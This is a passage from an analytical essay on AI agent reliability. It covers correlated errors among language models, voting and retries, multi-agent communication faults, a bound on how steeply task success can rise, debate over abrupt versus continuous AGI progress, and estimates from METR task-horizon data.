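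Much of the overlap came from one geometric error. To test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Of the 158 pairs from different tools in which both programs failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language did not prevent such matches either.

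Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three, which they present as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very poor program accounts for 218 of the original 387, and almost any two others can outvote it. Voting did not remove the shared fault. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, close to the 429 failures at the 95th percentile of single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have had fewer than one failure per million inputs.

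So voting protected against an unusually bad program but hardly at all against the common misunderstanding. That protection may still be worth having. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, cites a researcher who favoured several versions partly because nobody knows how to write one really good version.

### Models that make the same mistakes

The same pattern appears in larger collections of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

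Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture or a similar size. Accuracy also predicted agreement, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for the characteristics available in each dataset. On Helm, their regression implies that two models one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models, while sharing a company adds only about two points. They cite other research to suggest that models may be converging on similar internal representations, but did not test this.

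Another possible explanation is that the questions accurate models still get wrong have an especially tempting wrong option. Some may also have a wrong answer key, so two models that agree on the right answer are counted as sharing an error. In either case, a developer who replaces two weak models with two strong ones should expect a smaller share of the remaining errors to differ.

Shared errors also weaken the checks used to choose between routes. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

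How often models choose the same wrong answer indicates how well a vote can work, but alternative routes depend on whether the models fail on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 15 models on 305 four-option questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 84% of the questions and the best single model on 91%, but at least one model was right on 98%.

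The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was ten points more accurate than the average model, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. The vote lost to the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models with accuracies from 58% to 91%. A user who does not know which model is best could still gain from voting.

The 98% figure is weak evidence that the models supply many different routes. If all 15 models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on 98.7% of questions with four options. To benefit from the few correct answers, a user would also need a way to recognise them, such as looking up the law. All 15 models missed the same five questions, one of which referred to a resolution that the prompt did not include. Adding more models would not supply the missing document, but a route that includes a search might.

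### Prompting for different strategies

A developer with only one good model can ask it to work in different ways. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this on 50 problems from a mathematics competition. The open model gpt-oss-120b attempted each problem up to eight times, and a weighted vote chose the answer. When every attempt used the same prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

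In three other runs, some attempts used prompts that told the model to start with small cases, work backwards, or classify the problem before solving it. The model solved 40, 40 and 38 problems in these runs. Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse, but all three scores are within one standard deviation of the baseline, so the experiment found no gain but did not establish any harm. With the new strategies alone, the model solved 37, 39 and 36 problems in one run each, so weaker methods may have offset any benefit from variety.

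Nitarach's explanation for the result does not hold. He estimates that errors across the model's attempts are already negatively correlated, which would leave nothing for different prompts to improve. But he applies the correlation formula to one problem at a time, using that problem's own success rate. With N attempts, the formula then always gives −1/(N − 1), whether or not the attempts are related. His estimates of −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three reflect only the number of attempts.

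The experiment also used only a vote to choose between the answers from different routes. If a strategy reached the correct answer once in eight attempts, that answer would usually have lost to a more common wrong one. Figures from the competition's organisers suggest that gpt-oss-120b could solve about 45 or 46 problems within 20 attempts, compared with 42 in the best voted run. Different strategies might therefore help when a verifier chooses the answer, even if they don't help with a vote, but Nitarach did not test a verifier.

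### Training and the range of solutions

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could reduce the number of methods a model tries. Suppose method A solves 70% of tasks and method B solves the other 30%, but the model cannot tell which one a task needs. If it picks between them at random with equal probability on each attempt, it solves 50% of tasks on the first attempt and 99.9% within ten. If training teaches it to always choose A, it solves 70% on the first attempt, and further attempts don't help. The trained model is better for a user who needs an answer at once, but worse for a user who can check many answers.

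Training does not have to remove method B entirely to have this effect. If the model still chooses B 5% of the time, it solves 82% of tasks within ten attempts and nearly all of them within 100, but it needs far more attempts to find B than it did before training. Training could also have the opposite effect if it taught the model a successful method it had never used.

The evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which found that code written by a language model varied less than the code in its training data. The loss of variety was worse in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer. Changing the prompt or the sampling settings did not remove the loss. But people may prefer a familiar style, so this result does not show that rewarding correct answers also narrows the range of methods.

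By contrast, gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, still finds new solutions when it makes more attempts. According to the organisers' figures that Nitarach cites, it solved about 49 of the 50 competition problems within 100 attempts, although only about 69% of its individual attempts succeeded. Training evidently did not confine it to one answer per problem. These figures do not show that training widened its range, because the model might have solved as many problems before. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training, with many attempts per problem, and count the distinct methods in its correct solutions.

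### Alternative paths between agents

Routes can also be paths along which agents pass information to each other. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected faults into messages between language-model agents. Wang and colleagues report that systems with a flat layout kept a 53% success rate under these faults, while systems that passed messages along a chain or through a hierarchy kept about 3%. They attribute the difference to an alternative path that preserved the information in the flat layout.

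Redundancy alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If each path worked only 3% of the time, it would take about 25 independent paths to reach 53%, so the paths in the flat layout must have been individually more reliable, perhaps because they were shorter or because a fault affected only one of them. Injected message faults are also more like broken hardware than a shared misunderstanding. A second path can deliver a lost message, but if the sender has misread the task, both paths carry the same mistake.

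Agents' routes can become less independent when the agents communicate. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 failed discussions between agents, on subjects from medicine to coding. Many of the failures emerged after agents first saw each other's answers. Agents sometimes agreed too early or suppressed a correct minority answer. The sample contains only failures, so it does not show that discussion does more harm than good. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, copies of a model became much more accurate when they read each other's answers. Developers can keep some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by having agents finish their own attempts before comparing them, and by checking minority answers against evidence before discarding them.

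## How much sharpness survives in realistic tasks

Most real tasks mix steps that allow corrections with steps that don't. An agent booking a trip can search again or reopen a page, but it can't take back a payment. Suppose a task has 100 steps. At 90 of them, a check catches 90% of errors and the agent can retry as often as necessary. At the other ten, every error is final. Retries cut the failure rate at each of the 90 steps about tenfold, so those steps together are about as risky as nine steps without retries, and the whole task is about as risky as 19.

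An agent with 95% step accuracy completes this task 37% of the time, compared with 0.6% if no step allowed retries. It reaches 50% success at a step failure rate q of 3.6%, rather than 0.7% without retries. If q halved every year, the agent would reach 50% about two years and four months earlier. But going from 10% to 90% success would take only about a month less, because q would still have to fall 20-fold, compared with 22-fold without retries. Plotted against step accuracy p, the rise from 10% to 90% is about five times as wide as it would be without retries.

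The ten steps that allow no retry account for more than half of the remaining risk, and a few such steps can cancel the steeper rise in success that good retries would otherwise cause. If all 100 steps allow three tries with a perfect check, q, the chance that a single try fails, has to fall only 2.8-fold to raise success from 10% to 90%. It has to fall 3.9-fold if one of the steps allows no retry, and 16-fold if ten allow none. As the agent improves, the steps with three tries, whose failure rate is q³, soon become almost perfect, and only the steps without retries still matter.

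### The departures side by side

The effective chain length of a task, n_eff, follows directly from S and p:

n_eff = ln(S)/ln(p).

The next table applies each departure from the product model to a 100-step task.

| Version of the 100-step task | q at S = 50% | n_eff at S = 50% | Width in p | Fall in q from S = 10% to S = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product model | 0.0069 | 100 | 0.022 | 21.6-fold |
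| Correlation of 0.09 between steps (Beta model) | 0.028 | 24 | 0.088 | 21.5-fold |
| Unlimited retries, 90% detection | 0.065 | 10 | 0.18 | 18-fold |
| The same retries at 90 steps only | 0.036 | 19 | 0.11 | 20-fold |
| Three tries per step, perfect detection | 0.19 | 3.3 | 0.18 | 2.8-fold |
| Delayed recovery (r = 25%, b = 5%) | 0.039 | 17 | 0.16 | 30-fold |
| Voting until one answer leads by three | 0.16 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 2.4-fold |
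| Three separate routes, or three whole attempts with a perfect check | 0.016 | 44 | 0.027 | 5.3-fold |
| Three routes that share 50 steps | 0.012 | 58 | 0.029 | 15-fold |
| The agent always misreads 15% of tasks | 0.0053 | 131 | S never reaches 90% | S never reaches 90% |

Every departure except the permanent misreading moves the rise to a higher failure rate, so an improving agent reaches it earlier. These departures also widen the rise when it is plotted against p, mostly because of this shift.

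On the log q axis, weak correlation and imperfect retries barely change the width of the rise in success. Perfect retries, votes and separate routes make the rise much steeper, because a single error no longer makes the task fail. Only delayed recovery and permanent misreading make it more gradual. Success on nearly all real tasks will therefore rise less sharply than the product model predicts when plotted against step accuracy, but often just as sharply or more so when plotted against time or computing power, where failure rates tend to fall by constant factors.

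### Answers with few decisive tokens

A chain can also be short in effect because most of its steps hardly matter. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue this for the tokens of a long answer. They distinguish k key tokens, which depend on distant context or general knowledge, from the other n − k, which grammar and the nearby text largely determine. The two groups have different error rates, and the chance of a correct answer is about

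(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k).

By one estimate, 5% to 10% of tokens are key. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens are almost never wrong, the answer is correct about 40% of the time. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time.

However, this comparison also removes 91% of the errors. If 1% is the average error rate over all tokens and the errors are concentrated in the key ones, each key token is wrong 11% of the time and the answer is correct in only 0.003% of attempts. Concentrating the same errors in fewer tokens therefore doesn't help. The effective chain is shorter only if errors at the other tokens are harmless, or if the 1% is the error rate for key tokens alone.

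The 5% to 10% figure comes from other studies and doesn't count decisive tokens either. One of these studies, by Fang and colleagues, found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. Models with lower prediction error on those tokens performed better on other tasks (a correlation of −0.96), while error on the remaining tokens hardly correlated with performance at all. This is good evidence that the 9% matter more on average, but a token can be decisive without depending on distant context. For example, a wrong digit in the last line of a calculation makes the answer wrong, even if the line above completely determines the correct digit.

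Arbuzov and colleagues also claim that success need not fall exponentially as answers get longer, which would require the number of key tokens, k, to grow more slowly than the total number, n. If k grows with the logarithm of n, success falls as a power of n, and if k stops growing, success stops falling. But if a constant 9% of tokens are key, k grows in proportion to n, and success still falls exponentially, though 11 times more slowly than if every token were key. They support a limit on k by citing a method that compresses a model's context by 99% while losing less than 1.5% in accuracy. This indicates that models can do without most of what they have read, but it doesn't show that they have few chances to go wrong in what they write.

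They also argue that uniform errors could not explain why voting improves accuracy so much. But voting can help under the product model too, as long as the right answer is the most common one.

Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. If they are right that a constant share of errors is harmless, the curve moves to error rates about 11 times as high and keeps its width on a logarithmic axis. A limit on k would matter more, because longer answers would then not need lower error rates.

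### The flattest curve that independent steps allow

No arrangement of routes, votes and retries can make success rise more gradually than in a chain if the steps are independent and equally reliable, and if one more successful step never turns a successful task into a failure. Ellis, Keller and Lifshitz (2016) prove the general result, which they describe as well known, in *Stability versions of Erdős-Ko-Rado type theorems, via isoperimetry*. In the terms used here, n_eff never increases as p increases, and it stays constant only in a pure chain, where the task succeeds exactly when a fixed set of steps all succeed.

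The proof combines two facts. Call a step pivotal if its outcome decides whether the task succeeds, given the outcomes of all the others, and let I be the expected number of pivotal steps. A result known as Russo's lemma equates the slope of the success curve with I:

dS/dp = I.

This makes sense because a small increase in p changes the result only when it turns a failure into a success at a pivotal step. The other fact is an inequality that gives the smallest possible value of I for a given success rate:

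p·I ≥ S·ln(S)/ln(p).

Together they give

dS/dp ≥ n_eff·S/p.

The right-hand side is the slope of a pure chain with n_eff steps, which passes through the same point. So any arrangement's curve is at least as steep as the curve of a chain with the same S at the same p, measured at that point. Changing the horizontal axis multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so the comparison does not depend on the axis.

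Ellis, Keller and Lifshitz (2017), in *On a biased edge isoperimetric inequality for the discrete cube*, prove the inequality by adding one step at a time. Let a be the chance that the task succeeds if the new step succeeds, and b the chance if it fails. Then S = pa + (1 − p)b, and the new step is pivotal with probability a − b. Write L(x) for ln(x)/ln(p). If the inequality holds for the remaining steps, it is enough to show that

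p·a·L(a) + (1 − p)·b·L(b) + p(a − b) ≥ S·L(S).

The two sides are equal when a = b. As a grows from there, the left side increases by at least as much as the right, so the inequality still holds.

For example, three 20-step routes that share ten steps have an effective chain length of 13.1 at p = 0.90, 11.3 at p = 0.95 and 10.1 at p = 0.99. At p = 0.95 the task succeeds 56% of the time, and its success rate rises by about 7.7 percentage points for each point of step accuracy. A chain of 11.3 steps would also succeed 56% of the time, but its success rate would rise by only 6.7 points.

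The result also limits the width of the transition. The effective chain length at 90% success cannot exceed the one at 10%, so q never has to fall more than about 22-fold to raise success from 10% to 90%. On the log q axis, the product model therefore gives the most gradual rise that independent steps can produce if they all improve together. A step that is twice as risky as the others fits the theorem if we count it as two steps.

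Three of the conditions often fail in practice. Some probabilities do not improve with p, as in the table's rows for delayed recovery and permanent misreading. If an agent misreads 15% of tasks however accurate it is otherwise, n_eff grows without limit as p approaches 1, because the remaining failures do not depend on step accuracy. Subskills can improve at different rates. Steps can also depend on each other, or a benchmark can mix easy tasks with hard ones, which is probably the main reason METR's average curves are so gradual. Retries and alternative routes alone cannot explain a rise that takes much more than a 22-fold fall in q, so researchers who find one should look for one of these causes.

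### Skills that every route needs

If every route requires the same s steps, n_eff can't fall below s. As p approaches 1, n_eff approaches s, because the agent can work around a failure at any other step. In the example with three routes, this limit is ten, the number of shared steps. The number of essential steps thus determines whether a task keeps the wide transition of a chain or has a much steeper one.

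When one essential skill improves separately from the rest, the formula is

S = p_e × R,

where p_e is the chance that the essential skill succeeds and R is the chance that everything else does, given that it has. This holds whether or not the skills are independent. If R stays constant, the curve for S is the curve for p_e multiplied by R. Suppose R is 60% and p_e rises from 5% to 95%. S then rises from 3% to 57%, and the rise is exactly as abrupt or gradual as the improvement in the skill itself.

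Often there is some way to do without the skill. If the task succeeds with probability R′ when the skill fails, then

S = R′ + p_e(R − R′).

With R at 60% and R′ at 40%, the same improvement in the skill raises S only from 41% to 59%. The size of the jump depends on how much succeeding at the skill helps, so finding a skill that models lack isn't enough to predict a jump. A skill that looks essential may also be unnecessary, since models have learned some composite tasks before one of the supposed components.

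### The argument from a missing piece

Some people who expect abrupt progress in AI compare general intelligence to a machine that hardly works until someone fits its last gear. In this view, researchers may assemble most of what a system needs and see little improvement, until they add the last piece and the system quickly becomes far more capable. In the formula, this is the case where R is already high, p_e is close to zero, and the missing skill has no good substitute.

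A more specific version concerns AI systems that improve AI. Suppose each improvement enables m more on average. If m is 0.8, one improvement leads to an average total of five, counting itself. If m is 0.95, the average total is 20, and at m = 1 it is infinite. A modest gain in research ability could therefore separate systems that soon stop improving from systems that continue. This threshold does not require any skill to be completely missing below it.

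Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that progress will probably be continuous, because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself. He therefore expects someone to build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and expects that version to transform the world already. His "slow takeoff" could still be fast by ordinary standards, since he expects the weaker systems to speed up economic growth considerably. In later exchanges with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of abrupt progress, he added that small ideas rarely have big effects in large industries without a lot of further work.

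Under the product model, an agent that is "slightly worse" at each step can be far worse at the whole task. On a 1,000-step task, an agent that is right 99.9% of the time at each step succeeds in 37% of attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time succeeds in 0.004%. The weaker agent does about as well on 100-step tasks as the stronger one does on 1,000-step tasks. If shorter tasks are also valuable, the weaker agent will already have changed the economy a good deal before the stronger one arrives. Christiano's argument is therefore more convincing for the economy as a whole than for any particular task, and least convincing where only the complete task has value.

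AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the history of technology to assess how likely sudden jumps are. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare, and the researchers had verified around five. They found none of the arguments for an exception near AGI convincing, but considered the question open. AI Impacts published the review in February 2018 and last updated it in May 2020, so it predates most of the evidence from current language models.

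The base rate excludes measures that rise from zero for the first time. This omission matters for the missing-piece argument, which predicts that a measure will stay at zero until an essential skill arrives. AI Impacts discusses such cases separately and argues that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some broader measure that was already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. People usually have other ways to pursue an important goal, so R′ is seldom zero. This is a good reply for most economic goals. It is weaker for goals that nobody has found a way to reach, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it may not have examined very broad measures properly.

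Another argument in the review is closer to the product model. A system that replaces a person at a job needs to reach a minimum level in every skill the job requires, and by then it may be far better than people at some of them. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when the cars become common. AI Impacts replies that one type of system often replaces another without a large jump, and that new technology usually helps people before it replaces them.

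If a person can supply the missing skill, employers benefit from each rise in R long before AI can do the whole job. When the AI acquires the skill, the success rate changes little, although the cost may fall sharply. Coding agents that save programmers time but still need supervision fit this pattern. The pattern doesn't hold when bringing in a person takes too long, or when the work involves so many small decisions that a person would have to make most of them.

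The review also questions whether intelligence might depend on a single undiscovered algorithm, because large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things. It makes a similar point about self-improvement, that feedback loops are common but few go fast and far enough to dominate everything else. Both replies assume that AGI is like other technologies, which proponents of a jump deny.

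Multiplying probabilities does little to support the missing-piece argument. If p_e improves smoothly, S does too, and the transition on the log q axis is no narrower for a long chain of smoothly improving steps than for a short one. The argument requires a skill that arrives abruptly, has no good substitute and comes after most of the others. Small models sometimes acquire a skill abruptly during training, but the average point at which they acquire it can still shift smoothly with model size. An abrupt gain in one training run is therefore weaker evidence for a jump across generations of models than it seems.

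### How many months the rise would take

METR's data allow a rough estimate in calendar time. In April 2025, METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its results, with a 50% horizon of about an hour. In February 2026, it added Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. That is 3.6 doublings in ten and a half months, or about one every three months. METR changed its task suite between the two measurements, and both have wide error bars, so the estimate assumes that horizons double every three to four months.

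We also have to assume that progress moves the curve without changing its shape. Ord reports that κ changed little as models improved, and METR finds very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons. The assumption is less secure for the latest models, because their fitted curves are flatter.

| Success rate measured | Growth in horizons from S = 10% to S = 90% | Doublings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
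| One task, rising hazard (w = 2) | 4.7-fold | 2.2 | 7–9 months |
| One task, constant hazard | 22-fold | 4.4 | 13–18 months |
| Average over tasks of one length, κ = 0.6 | 171-fold | 7.4 | 22–30 months |
| Average over tasks of one length, slope fitted to Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,400-fold | 10.5 | 31–42 months |

A company that wants to automate one procedure could therefore see its success rate rise from 10% to 90% in about a year, while the average over many procedures of the same length takes two years or more to make the same rise.

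For tasks that take people two hours, the fitted success rate rises from 33% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 75% for Claude Opus 4.6. With the same two horizons, κ = 0.6 predicts a rise from 35% to 79%, while a constant hazard predicts a rise from 24% to 89%. The flatter κ = 0.6 curve matches better, but this is expected because the estimate of κ comes from much of the same data, and an independent test would use new tasks.

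Success at real jobs may rise later than these estimates suggest. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that software can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. If a job also requires code that colleagues can maintain, the automatic score measures something closer to R, and the success rate that matters to an employer is p_e × R. If p_e levels off at 80%, the success rate for the whole job does too, however long the agent's measured horizon becomes.

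Task length is also a poor measure of the number of steps. METR does not treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent's chance of getting all 1,000 problems right is therefore weak evidence of its chance of completing a single 1,000-hour project.

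### When a benchmark rises faster

A benchmark score that rose from 10% to 90% within six months would have risen faster than any estimate in the table. This could happen if horizons in that field were doubling faster than in METR's tasks. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed widely.

A benchmark average may also rise sharply because the questions vary little in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the average rises almost as steeply as success on a single question. Designers can cause this unintentionally, for example by discarding every question that current models can answer. Allowing several attempts per question, and selecting an answer with a reliable check or a vote, would make the rise even steeper.

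Part of a rise can also come from changes in the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and retries. For example, retries that caught 90% of errors raised success on the 100-step task from 0.6% to 59% with the same model. On a graph that plots an old model without retries next to a new one with them, all of this gain would appear to come from the new model. Users who adopt the better harness benefit too, but the gain happens once and should not be extrapolated as a trend. Running the old model in the new harness would separate the two effects.

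Correcting a test set can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, and a model solves 95% of the valid ones but never matches a wrong key. It scores 76% on the original test and 95% after the designers remove the faulty questions. Researchers can avoid mistaking this difference for progress by scoring old and new models on the corrected set.

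Training aimed at the benchmark is harder to rule out. A developer who trains a model on many similar puzzles can raise p for every step those puzzles require, and so make S rise steeply with little improvement on other tasks. Testing the model on new tasks that need the same skills in an unfamiliar form would show how much of the gain carries over.

A fast rise that remains after all these comparisons still would not establish that the model had gained a missing skill, because ordinary progress on equally difficult questions can look the same. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test each component skill separately before and after the rise. The missing-skill explanation would be much more credible if one skill had jumped while the others barely changed, and if tasks that did not need that skill had improved little.
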